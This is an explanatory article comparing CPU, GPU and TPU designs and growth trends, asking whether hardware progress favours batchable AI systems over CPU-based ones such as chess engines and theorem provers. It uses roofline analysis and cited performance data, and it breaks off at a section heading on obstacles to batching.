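# GPU-based or CPU-based AI: which of them hardware trends favour, and what follows for architecture

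## CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and the argument about their growth

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs ordinary software on laptops, phones and servers. Engineers first designed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw video-game images, but it now does most of the arithmetic behind artificial neural networks. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) does little besides this arithmetic. GPUs, TPUs and similar chips are called accelerators, which are processors specialised for doing many calculations in parallel.

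A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, must run its neural network on an accelerator to be competitive, so it is a GPU-based system. The chess program Stockfish and most automatic theorem provers are CPU-based systems because they do their main work on ordinary processors, with or without a neural network. Accelerators have been gaining arithmetic speed faster than CPUs, and some people conclude that GPU-based systems will therefore outgrow CPU-based ones and that research will shift towards them.

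### How a CPU and a GPU spend their transistors

CPU designers try to make a single sequence of instructions (a thread) finish as quickly as possible. The main difficulty is avoiding waits, because fetching a number from main memory takes far longer than adding two numbers. A large part of the chip therefore goes to caches, small fast memories that keep recently used data close to the arithmetic units. Other circuits handle branches, where the program's next step depends on a result that is not ready yet. The CPU predicts the result, continues along the predicted path, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. The textbook chapter *Domain-Specific Architectures* lists other such techniques, including out-of-order execution (running later instructions whose inputs are ready) and speculative prefetching (loading data before the program needs it). All of these help programs whose next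 step is hard to predict.

The *Introduction* to GPU programming from NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs, describes a CPU as running a few tens of threads, each as fast as possible, and a GPU as running thousands, each more slowly but with much greater total throughput. A GPU uses most of its transistors for arithmetic and fewer for caching and control.

A GPU needs less control circuitry because its units work in step. It consists of blocks called streaming multiprocessors, each of which runs threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction at the same time on different data (*Hardware*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*). If a program branches and only five of the 32 threads take the branch, the other 27 sit idle until those five finish. Heemstra (2024), in *Hardware accelerated intelligent theorem proving*, estimates that for chips of similar age and price,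 a GPU is roughly 10 to 100 times slower than a CPU on sequential work and 10 to 100 times faster on parallel work.

The GPU also copes with slow memory by switching between groups of threads. When one group is waiting for data, the multiprocessor runs another that already has its data. This works only if there are plenty of groups to switch between, so a program with too little parallel work leaves the chip waiting on memory even when the memory has bandwidth to spare.

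Many slow cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) estimates that a core running four times faster uses about as much power as 16 of the slower ones, which together do four times the work of the fast core. *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (Suarez, Amaya and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the GPU's lower power per operation to its lower clock frequency.

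Two later additions suit GPUs to neural networks in particular. The first is the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers at once. NVIDIA introduced it in 2017. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the original version multiplied two 4×4 blocks and added a third, performing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. The second is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips millimetres from the processor, connected to it by thousands of short wires where an ordinary circuit board has room for hundreds.

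NVIDIA's current platform contains a chip of each type. NVIDIA gives its Vera CPU 88 cores, improved branch prediction and a shared cache of 162 megabytes, and its memory delivers up to 1.2 terabytes per second. The Rubin GPU has 224 streaming multiprocessors, with Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* counting 896 tensor cores among them, and its memory delivers up to 22 terabytes per second, about 18 times as much. None of this comes free. Comparing top server-class chips of 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's B300 GPU drew 2.2 to 3.1 times the power of the leading CPUs and cost almost five times as much. (Their power figures are thermal design power, or TDP, the power that a chip's cooling is designed for, which is only a rough stand-in for actual use.)

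### The TPU's grid of multipliers

Google's engineers took specialisation further. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first TPU, which is built around a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Before a calculation starts, each cell of the grid receives one of the network's weights, the numbers that the network has learned. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell at a time. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the sum down. The chip can therefore fetch a number from memory once and use it in many multiplications. Control circuits occupy just 2% of the chip. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* notes that having so little control per arithmetic unit makes the chip efficient but limits how far its calculations can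 vary with the data. According to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, the main difference from a GPU is still that a TPU relies on a few very large multiplying units, which a compiler schedules in advance, while a GPU schedules work across thousands of small cores as it runs.

### One input and 256 inputs

A small calculation shows which workloads suit these designs. A neural network layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, which fill 33.6 megabytes at two bytes each. Applying the layer to one input vector takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 33.6 million floating-point operations. The usual measure of a chip's peak arithmetic speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that it can move to or from main memory.

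NVIDIA's H100, a widely used datacenter GPU, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. It needs 10 microseconds to read the layer's weights and 0.03 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

If the chip processes 256 inputs together, as a batch, it uses each weight 256 times per fetch. Reading the weights still takes 10 microseconds, and moving the inputs and outputs adds about one more. The arithmetic now takes 8.7 microseconds, but it can run at the same time. The table compares this with a CPU that has a bandwidth of 0.5 terabytes per second, which Dive into Deep Learning gives as typical, and a peak of 2 trillion FLOP/s, the 2021 edition's figure for an Amazon server chip.

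| | GPU, 1 input | GPU, 256 inputs | CPU, 1 input | CPU, 256 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving data (microseconds) | 10 | 11 | 67 | 75 |
| Arithmetic (microseconds) | 0.03 | 8.7 | 17 | 4,300 |
| Time until the results are ready (microseconds) | 10 | 11 | 67 | 4,300 |
| Results per second | 100,000 | 23 million | 15,000 | 60,000 |

The third row is latency, the time from asking for a result to having it. The last row is throughput, the amount of work finished per second. The GPU is about seven times faster than the CPU with a single input and nearly 400 times faster with 256, although its latency hardly changes.

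These are best cases, which assume that both chips reach their peak rates and that the weights come from main memory, as they generally must when a network is too large for the cache. They also leave out the time needed to start a GPU operation, which Dive into Deep Learning puts at 10 to 100 microseconds when a Python program issues operations one at a time. For a single input, that delay could eliminate the GPU's lead. Some newer server CPUs also have matrix units, which would narrow the gap at 256 inputs.

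Energy follows the same pattern. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so an H100 drawing its full 700 watts for 10 microseconds uses 0.007 joules on the single input. Processing a batch of 256 reduces the energy per result by a factor of more than 200.

Batching adds delay, because requests wait in a queue until the batch is full. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that larger batches lengthen the wait for each request but reduce the energy per unit of work. If a program needs the result for one input before it can choose the next, it cannot collect a batch of 256. A computation is hard to batch when it cannot supply enough similar, independent work at one moment to keep an accelerator busy.

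### Training and inference

Large batches are easier to fill when training a neural network than when using it for inference. Training finds the network's weights from a stored dataset, and nobody is waiting for any single answer, so the developer can make batches large. Inference runs the finished network on new inputs, which arrive when users or other programs send them, often with a limit on the response time.

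That limit can undo a GPU's advantage. In Google's datacenters around 2015, Jouppi and colleagues found that response-time limits left NVIDIA's K80 GPU so underused on inference that it was only a little faster than an Intel CPU of the same generation. Those chips are obsolete, but the problem persists in language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and can't begin the next until the current one is finished. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a billion-weight model serving one user on a consumer GPU, where the arithmetic for each token takes 12 microseconds but reading the weights takes 2.2 milliseconds.

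Google now makes one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and another for serving models and sampling from them, the TPU 8i (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). The TPU 8t has about a quarter more peak arithmetic throughput, while the TPU 8i has about 30% more memory bandwidth and three times as much fast on-chip memory.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for expecting GPU-based systems to pull ahead runs as follows.

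1. The performance of accelerators grows faster than the performance of CPUs.
2. An AI system gains from that growth only if its work can be batched.
3. People compare systems on the hardware of the day, usually under a time limit, a rule that gives each system the same number of seconds whatever chip it runs on.
4. Researchers build the kinds of system that win such comparisons.

Systems that are hard to batch therefore fall further behind with each generation of chips, and researchers build fewer of them. This process would reinforce itself, because a neglected design also misses out on the improvements that more researchers would have found. The batched design could win without being the better idea, even if it needed many times more arithmetic for the same answer, provided the price of arithmetic falls fast enough.

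Objections to premise 1 concern what "performance" means. Peak FLOP/s has grown fastest. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth has grown more slowly, and the figures in the single-input column above depend almost entirely on bandwidth. Newer GPUs also cost more and draw more power, so growth per chip overstates growth per dollar or per joule.

A different objection is that "only if" in premise 2 is too strong. A program that cannot batch its work on one problem may be able to run hundreds of problems side by side and pool their requests. Programmers may also find a version of the algorithm that requests many results at once. Newer GPUs can process even a single input faster. NVIDIA's B200 has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the H100 and would finish the one-input example in correspondingly less time. A further objection is that a system can use both chips, with its neural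 network on a GPU and its branching logic on a CPU.

Critics of premise 3 point out that a time limit is a convention. Researchers can instead cap reasoning steps, processor instructions, money or energy. The argument for an energy budget, measured in joules, is that one chip may use two or three times as much energy as the other in the same time. The choice of budget can also change which chip performs better. On one common type of network layer, *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) found that a GPU overtook Apple's low-power accelerator on throughput at a batch size of about 23, but did not overtake it on energy efficiency at any batch size up to 256.

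As for premise 4, researchers have reasons to build a system besides its place in a ranking. A theorem prover's users may care most that it runs on the machines they already own. Software also influences chip design. *How to Scale Your Model* presents the TPU as a bet on matrix multiplication that would have been costly if neural networks had not taken off or had changed in ways the chip could not handle, and it describes GPUs as changing quickly to fill the same niche. If chipmakers design for algorithms that are already popular, the trend in premise 1 partly results from researchers' choices, and a different popular algorithm might have led to different chips.

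The last objection accepts all four premises but disputes the conclusion. "Falling behind" is relative, and CPUs are still getting faster. A CPU-based system could fall further behind GPU-based systems every year and still be the sensible choice for a task it already does well enough, or for one where no GPU-based alternative exists.

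## How fast GPU and CPU performance have grown, and why

How quickly accelerators are pulling ahead of CPUs depends on the measure. Peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and performance per dollar have grown at very different rates, and a program speeds up only as fast as the resource that limits it improves.

### NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues gathered the specifications of 102 datacenter GPUs that NVIDIA released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), to each quantity Y, where t is the year. The annual growth rate is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. They ran the fit once on the top-performing GPU of each year and once on the whole set, which includes many cheaper cards. In the table, "about" marks a figure calculated by combining their published rates.

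| Annual growth | Top GPU of each year | All 102 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Release price | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Power (TDP) | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| 16-bit arithmetic per watt | 55.4% | about 55% |
| 16-bit arithmetic per dollar | about 37% | 40.8% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | 7.8% |

On the top GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.3 years and memory bandwidth every 2.7 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 12,000-fold over 18 years and bandwidth about 100-fold. Small batches, whose speed depends on bandwidth, have therefore gained far less than large ones.

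The top GPU's TDP went from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Allowing for power still leaves growth of 55% a year, but allowing for price cuts it to about 37%. Bandwidth per dollar has barely moved: at 5.6% a year it takes nearly 13 years to double. (These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real rate is somewhat higher.)

The price figures are the weakest part of the data. NVIDIA seldom publishes prices for its best datacenter chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the GPUs from the per-dollar analysis. The speeds are theoretical peaks at a clock rate that the chip can hold only briefly. GPUs released before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the data use their 32-bit speed instead.

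Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found a similar rate using a different method. It estimated quarterly purchases of 24 accelerator models from 2023 to 2025, then divided their combined performance by the money spent. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year after adjusting for inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or 45% before adjustment. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same measured performance.

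In Epoch AI's series, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The three years of data include only one such move, so the 49% could change a lot after another generation.

Estimates that treat tensor cores differently come out lower. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, or grew about 35% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch's wider mix of devices and to its analysing tensor-core speed separately from ordinary arithmetic. They prefer to pool the two, because both kinds of unit compete for the same chip area. They also cite the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who found growth of 23% a year across GPUs of every class, excluding tensor cores. The pooled figure is the relevant one for programs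 that do large matrix multiplications in 16 bits, but performance has grown much more slowly for programs that can't use tensor cores.

### Google's TPUs

TPUs show much the same pattern. The table combines JAX's *TPU Hardware Reference*, which lists speeds per core, with the per-chip figures for the last three chips in Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
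|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 46 | 0.7 |
| TPU v3 | 140 | 0.8 |
| TPU v4 | 276 | 1.2 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 2.8 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 918 | 1.6 |
| TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 7.4 |

Google announced the TPU v2 in 2017 and Ironwood in 2025. Between them, peak arithmetic rose 50-fold and memory bandwidth about 10-fold, or 63% and 34% a year. Both rates are close to NVIDIA's, which suggests that the trend doesn't depend on one company's design.

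The next generation, released in 2026, is harder to place on this scale because Google advertises its speed on 4-bit numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi give the TPU 8t a peak of 12.6 quadrillion operations per second in that format, while Ironwood's fastest listed format is 8-bit, at 4.6 quadrillion. The TPU 8t's figure is 2.7 times as high, but they also say that native 4-bit arithmetic doubles throughput, so its peak would be only about 1.4 times Ironwood's in the same format.

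The TPU 8t's memory bandwidth is 11.5% lower than Ironwood's. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* attributes this to Google's choice of slower memory, which improves manufacturing yield and lowers the cost of each chip. Google still claims that the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar and up to twice its performance per watt. On November 9, 2026, Google announced two more chips, the TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts them as Google's third and fourth new TPU systems in a single year. They go on sale in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition*.

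### CPUs: one thread and the whole chip

For CPUs, single-thread speed and the combined throughput of all cores have followed different trends. The main industry benchmark, SPEC CPU, has a score for each. SPECspeed times a single application on a system, while SPECrate measures throughput (Tom's Hardware, *New server-focused SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarking suite*).

Single-thread speed was once the faster-growing of the two. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* reports that processor performance on SPEC's integer programs grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% from then until 2011, 12% until 2015, and only 3.5% after that. Later evidence is thin. A reader commenting on The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) estimated that high-end PCs roughly doubled in performance between 2018 and 2025. That would be about 10% a year, but it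 is one person's impression and does not separate faster cores from extra ones. Single-core tests also overstate how fast a core runs when the others are busy, because the tested core has the chip's whole memory bandwidth to itself.

Whole-chip throughput has grown much faster. Uptime Institute's *Flagship servers push peak performance and lift efficiency* (2026) compares top servers released in 2021 and 2025 and finds gains in peak performance of up to 200% for AMD and 280% for Intel. Over four years, that is a factor of 3 for AMD, or 32% a year, and a factor of 3.8 for Intel, or 40% a year. Most of Intel's gain came from extra cores, since its largest server chips went from 40 high-performance cores to 128.

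At the fitted rate of 68.7% a year, the 16-bit arithmetic of the top GPU grows about eightfold in four years. Set beside a CPU gain of 3 or 3.8 times, that implies that the GPU's lead more than doubled. The comparison is rough, though, for several reasons:

- The GPU figure is a theoretical peak for a single kind of arithmetic. Uptime Institute describes its gains in terms of server work, with one 2025 machine handling the transactions of three from 2021.
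- "Up to" marks the best case for the CPUs, while the GPU rate is the slope of a line through 18 years of chips.
- The GPU's price more than doubles in four years at its fitted rate, so a buyer with a fixed budget sees about 3.6 times the arithmetic instead of eight.

Uptime Institute also reports that CPU servers became up to 200% more efficient, or up to 32% a year. On the top GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic per watt grew by 55% a year. The CPU gains vary with load. AMD's 2025 servers improved most when 50% to 75% busy, and Intel's perform best above 75%.

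Memory bandwidth has grown at roughly the same rate in GPUs and CPUs. AMD's 2021 server chips had eight memory channels of 25.6 gigabytes per second each, for a total of 205. Its 2025 flagships have 12 channels of 48 gigabytes per second, for a total of 576. That is a 2.8-fold increase in four years, or about 30% a year, almost exactly the fitted rate for top GPUs. GPUs have more than ten times as much bandwidth as these CPUs. Two product generations don't establish a trend, but the figures suggest that the GPU lead in work that depends on bandwidth is large and fairly steady rather than widening.

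### Why the gap seemed to be closing in 2019

*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs released since 2000, found the opposite of premise 1. Most CPUs had about a tenth of a GPU's peak speed on 32-bit numbers, but the ratio was moving towards parity. Intel's Xeon Platinum 9282 came close to a high-end gaming GPU, and it had more than half the 32-bit speed of NVIDIA's V100, the most powerful GPU in the survey.

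The CPUs had caught up by adding cores, raising clock speeds and widening their SIMD instructions. A SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") instruction applies the same operation to several numbers at once, as a GPU does on a larger scale.

The survey was correct about 32-bit arithmetic, but the V100 also had tensor cores, which raised its peak from about 16 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers to 125 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The Xeon had no comparable unit. Most neural networks can use 16-bit numbers, and for those the V100's lead was closer to 15-fold than to twofold.

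A table in Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*, shows how much of the later growth went through tensor cores:

| | V100 | A100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, ordinary cores (trillion FLOP/s) | 31.4 | 78 | 134 | 80 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
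| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |

Between NVIDIA's V100 in 2017 and its B200 in 2024, tensor-core speed rose 18-fold, or 51% a year. The speed of the ordinary cores rose only 2.5-fold, or 14% a year, which is less than half the rate at which server CPU throughput grew between 2021 and 2025. The ordinary cores were also slower in the B200 than in the H200. On these figures, there is no reason to expect GPUs to improve faster than CPUs for programs with plenty of parallel work but no large matrix multiplications.

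The most recent generation also breaks the pattern, because memory bandwidth grew faster than 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU, now in full production, at 4,000 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth (earlier descriptions gave 22). These are 1.8 and 2.4 times the B200's figures. 16-bit arithmetic therefore grew 33% a year over two years, half the long-run rate. NVIDIA put more of the improvement into 4-bit arithmetic, where the advertised peak rose from 20,000 to 50,000 trillion operations per second. One generation is not enough to establish a new trend, but it fits the view that designers now regard memory as the tighter limit.

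### Power limits and the cost of an instruction

The slowdown in single-thread speed has a physical cause. Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. Suppose a manufacturer makes each transistor smaller by a factor k in every dimension and lowers the voltage by the same factor. The transistor can then switch k times faster, and its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) also falls by k. Its power use is proportional to

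capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

which falls by k². But k² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Each generation of CPUs could therefore have more transistors and a faster clock without running hotter.

Transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off, so voltage stopped falling and the rule failed. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink and increase in clock speed raise the heat per square millimetre by k². CPU makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors for more cores, which don't speed up a program with only one thread.

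Sun and colleagues were more cautious about concluding that Dennard scaling had ended. In their data, GPU power per square millimetre stayed between 1.2 and 1.8 watts for most manufacturing generations. It was unusually high for the newest generation, but they had data on only eight of those GPUs. However, designers can hold this number steady by slowing the clock or shutting down idle circuits, and Sun and colleagues credit such techniques with keeping the trend going. GPUs also had more room than CPUs to raise their clock speeds, which tripled from about 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz over the survey but remained below the speeds CPUs had reached years earlier.

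Once heat limits a chip, doing more arithmetic requires using less energy on each operation. Much of that energy goes into handling instructions. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, puts the energy needed to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect its inputs at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process. A 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

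A tensor core spreads that overhead over many operations. Dally puts the arithmetic in one of its 16-bit matrix instructions at 110 picojoules, to which overhead adds 22%. If the instruction performs 64 multiply-adds, as the first tensor core did in each clock cycle, each multiply-add uses about 2 picojoules in total instead of 31.5.

These figures are for GPU instructions. A CPU instruction uses more energy because the CPU also predicts branches and reorders instructions, neither of which a matrix multiplication needs.

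### Gains that chipmakers can make only once

Dally's talk also breaks down the growth in how fast a single NVIDIA GPU runs a trained neural network. He gave a version of the talk a year earlier, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). Both versions start with the K20X of 2012, but the earlier one ends with the H100 and the later one with the B200, so comparing them shows where the latest improvement came from.

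| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions, including tensor-core operations | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| More chip area | none counted | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Dally rounds the last figure to 5,000. Performance rose nearly fivefold from the H100 to the B200. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled it, joining two chips into one doubled it again, and better transistors contributed a factor of 1.2.

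Most of these gains are hard to repeat. NVIDIA has already switched from single operations to matrix instructions, and the later column shows no further gain from this. Sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero, can at most double the speed because the hardware requires at least two of every four neighbouring values to be zero. It also works only for networks that developers have trimmed to fit this pattern. Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4, which leaves two more halvings before each number is a single bit, and accuracy falls as the formats shrink. Chipmakers can keep adding silicon, but each addition raises the price and power consumption.

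The recurring gain comes from improvements in the manufacturing process, and it has been slow. These improvements contributed a factor of three over 12 years, which is less than 10% a year.

Shorter formats help with memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. A 4-bit weight takes a quarter of the bandwidth of a 16-bit one, so a chip can read four times as many weights per second from the same memory. CPUs benefit too, even if they have to convert the weights to a longer format before using them.

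Stacked memory gave bandwidth a similar one-time increase. The first NVIDIA GPU to use it, the P100 of 2016, had a bandwidth of 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice the best of the previous generation. Stacked memory has since improved by 26.8% a year, about 14 percentage points faster than the conventional graphics memory it replaced. Buyers have paid for most of that improvement, so bandwidth per dollar has grown slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the current shortage of memory chips to widen the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth further.

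They also criticise "Huang's law", the claim that GPU performance for AI grows much faster than Moore's law would allow. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. IEEE Spectrum named Huang's law after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*. In the version NVIDIA presented in 2024, performance rose 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138% a year, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200.

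The P100's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the B200's is for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. At 16 bits without sparsity, the increase is from 19 to 2,250 trillion operations per second, or about 118-fold. The remaining factor of nearly nine comes almost entirely from changing the format and counting skipped zeros. Del Sozzo and colleagues also object that the law rests on only five GPUs. Their main concern is that anyone who extends the curve to predict future performance assumes that formats can keep shrinking, which they consider implausible on physical and functional grounds.

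Their own 68.7% has a milder form of the same problem, because it includes the arrival of 16-bit hardware and tensor cores, which they estimate raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Removing that gain from the 18-year rise would lower the annual rate to about 48%. They doubt that past rates will continue, since shorter formats and multi-chip GPUs may soon bring diminishing returns. Dally is more optimistic and expects a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. He has an obvious interest in the matter, but he also leads the research that would have to deliver that gain. The Rubin figures so far support the sceptics' view for 16-bit arithmetic and Dally's for 4-bit.

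### Where the investment goes

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Svenja Spanuth and Neil Thompson, one of Del Sozzo's co-authors, had earlier proposed an economic reason for CPUs to fall behind. Their argument starts from the high fixed cost of designing chips and building factories. For decades nearly everyone bought the same kind of processor, so every buyer helped pay for the next generation, and the better processors attracted more buyers.

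A specialised chip made little sense while CPUs were improving quickly, because a CPU would soon match it at a lower price. When CPU progress slowed, a specialised chip kept its advantage long enough to repay its design cost, and users with large, regular workloads began to switch. Each switch takes money away from CPU development, which slows CPUs further and gives more users a reason to switch. Users whose programs don't suit a specialised chip, or who are too few to pay for one, are left with CPUs that improve more slowly than they otherwise would have.

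The slow growth of single-thread speed is consistent with this account, but the end of Dennard scaling would have caused it anyway. Whole-chip throughput grew three- to fourfold in four years, which doesn't look like the result of underinvestment. Accelerator makers are also spending on CPUs, because accelerators need them. NVIDIA puts one Vera CPU in its racks for every two Rubin GPUs, and Google pairs its latest TPUs with its own Axion CPUs so that slow data preparation doesn't leave the TPUs idle. Demand for CPUs rose in 2026 as AI agents spread.

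CPU makers have also begun to adopt the matrix unit, the main technique behind accelerators' speed. Since 2023, each core in Intel's server chips has had one that can perform 512 multiply-adds on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. A chip with 128 cores running at 2 gigahertz therefore has a theoretical peak of about 260 trillion FLOP/s. Intel's 2021 flagship had no matrix unit and reached about 6 trillion FLOP/s using its 32-bit SIMD instructions.

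On this measure, Intel's CPUs improved more than 40-fold in four years, while the best NVIDIA GPU improved about eightfold. The GPU's lead in peak 16-bit arithmetic shrank from about 50-fold to about ninefold, much as Sun and colleagues would have predicted from their 32-bit data. The CPU gain is another one-time gain, and AMD's 2025 server chips had no equivalent. Standard benchmarks will hardly reflect it. The committee behind SPEC CPU 2026 tried to include two AI programs, but its portability rules ban hand-written calls to special instructions, and without those calls the programs no longer behaved as they do in practice.

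Matrix units make CPUs more competitive with GPUs for neural networks, but only on the kind of work that also suits a GPU. Intel's unit multiplies blocks of up to 16 rows at a time, and a single input fills only one row. A program that spends its time following branches gets no benefit from the unit, and its performance still depends on single-thread speed and the number of cores.

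## What makes a computation hard to batch

Premise 2 is that an AI system gains from faster accelerators only if its work can be batched. Whether a batch is large enough depends on one number for the program and one for the chip.

### Arithmetic intensity and machine balance

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte that it moves to or from main memory. A chip's machine balance is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth, which is also a number of operations per byte. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, compared the two in a formula that engineers still use:

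attainable speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Attainable speed rises linearly with intensity until intensity equals the machine balance, then stays flat. Memory limits the program below that point, and arithmetic limits it above.

A chip with faster arithmetic may not run a program any faster. When AMD replaced its Opteron X2 with the X4, peak arithmetic speed slightly more than quadrupled, but peak memory bandwidth stayed the same. The machine balance rose from 1.0 to 4.4, so by this formula a program with an intensity of 1 or less gained nothing from the new chip.

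For a neural network layer, the intensity is easy to work out. Suppose the layer has n inputs and n outputs, each weight takes 2 bytes, and the chip processes a batch of b inputs together. At two operations per weight for each input, it does 2bn² operations. The weights fill 2n² bytes, and the chip reads them once. The intensity is therefore

2bn² ÷ 2n² = b.

The batch needed to reach peak speed is about equal to the machine balance.

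This ignores the inputs and outputs, which add 4bn bytes and lower the intensity to b ÷ (1 + 2b/n). The correction is small for wide layers. With n = 4,096, a batch of 256 has an intensity of 228 instead of 256. The correction matters more for narrow layers, because the intensity cannot exceed n/2 at any batch size unless the chip keeps the inputs and outputs in its cache.

### The batch size that each GPU needs

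The next table applies these formulas to the 16-bit tensor-core speeds and memory bandwidths that Dongarra and colleagues list.

| | V100 | A100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine balance (operations per byte) | 139 | 156 | 206 | 281 |
| Batch needed for a layer with n = 4,096 | 149 | 169 | 229 | 326 |
| Share of peak speed at batch size 1 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The threshold doubled between 2017 and 2024, rising unevenly by an average of about 10% a year. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H200 but slower memory, so its balance is 295, higher than the B200's. Rubin's 16-bit figures give a balance of 208, back to the H200's level.

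Del Sozzo and colleagues found a much faster rise over a longer period, with 16-bit speed per unit of bandwidth growing 30.2% a year on the top GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. Much of that growth came from the introduction of tensor cores. The V100 raised the balance fivefold in one generation, from about 26 on the P100 of 2016, and no later generation has raised it nearly as much.

The balance of TPUs has risen similarly, from about 70 on the TPU v2 to about 310 on Ironwood. An ordinary CPU needs a much smaller batch. The one in the earlier 256-input example has a balance of 4, so a batch of four is enough to reach its modest peak. But a CPU with matrix units can need batches about as large as a GPU's. Intel's 128-core server chips, which have these units, have a theoretical peak of about 260 trillion FLOP/s, so they would need batches of more than 260 at any memory bandwidth below 1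 terabyte per second.

Shorter number formats can lower the threshold. With 4-bit weights, a chip that still multiplies 16-bit numbers needs only a quarter of the batch size it needs with 16-bit weights. If the arithmetic also switches to 4 bits, peak speed rises about fourfold and the threshold returns to roughly where it was.

### What hard-to-batch work gains from new chips

At batch size 1 the arithmetic intensity is about 1 operation per byte, so a B200 performs only 8 trillion operations per second out of a possible 2,250 trillion.

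The growth rates of the top GPUs quantify the earlier objection to "only if" in premise 2. At 68.7% a year, arithmetic speed grows about 190-fold in ten years, while bandwidth, at 29.6% a year, grows about 13-fold. Hard-to-batch work, which is limited by bandwidth, still gets faster, but it falls about 14-fold behind batched work on the same chips.

The GPU's lead over a CPU should stay roughly constant if the CPU runs the same network on one input at a time, because bandwidth has been growing at similar rates in both. The speed of single-threaded CPU programs has been growing by perhaps 3.5% to 10% a year, so a neural network's speed can still grow faster than theirs even if it never uses a batch larger than one.

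### Five obstacles to batching

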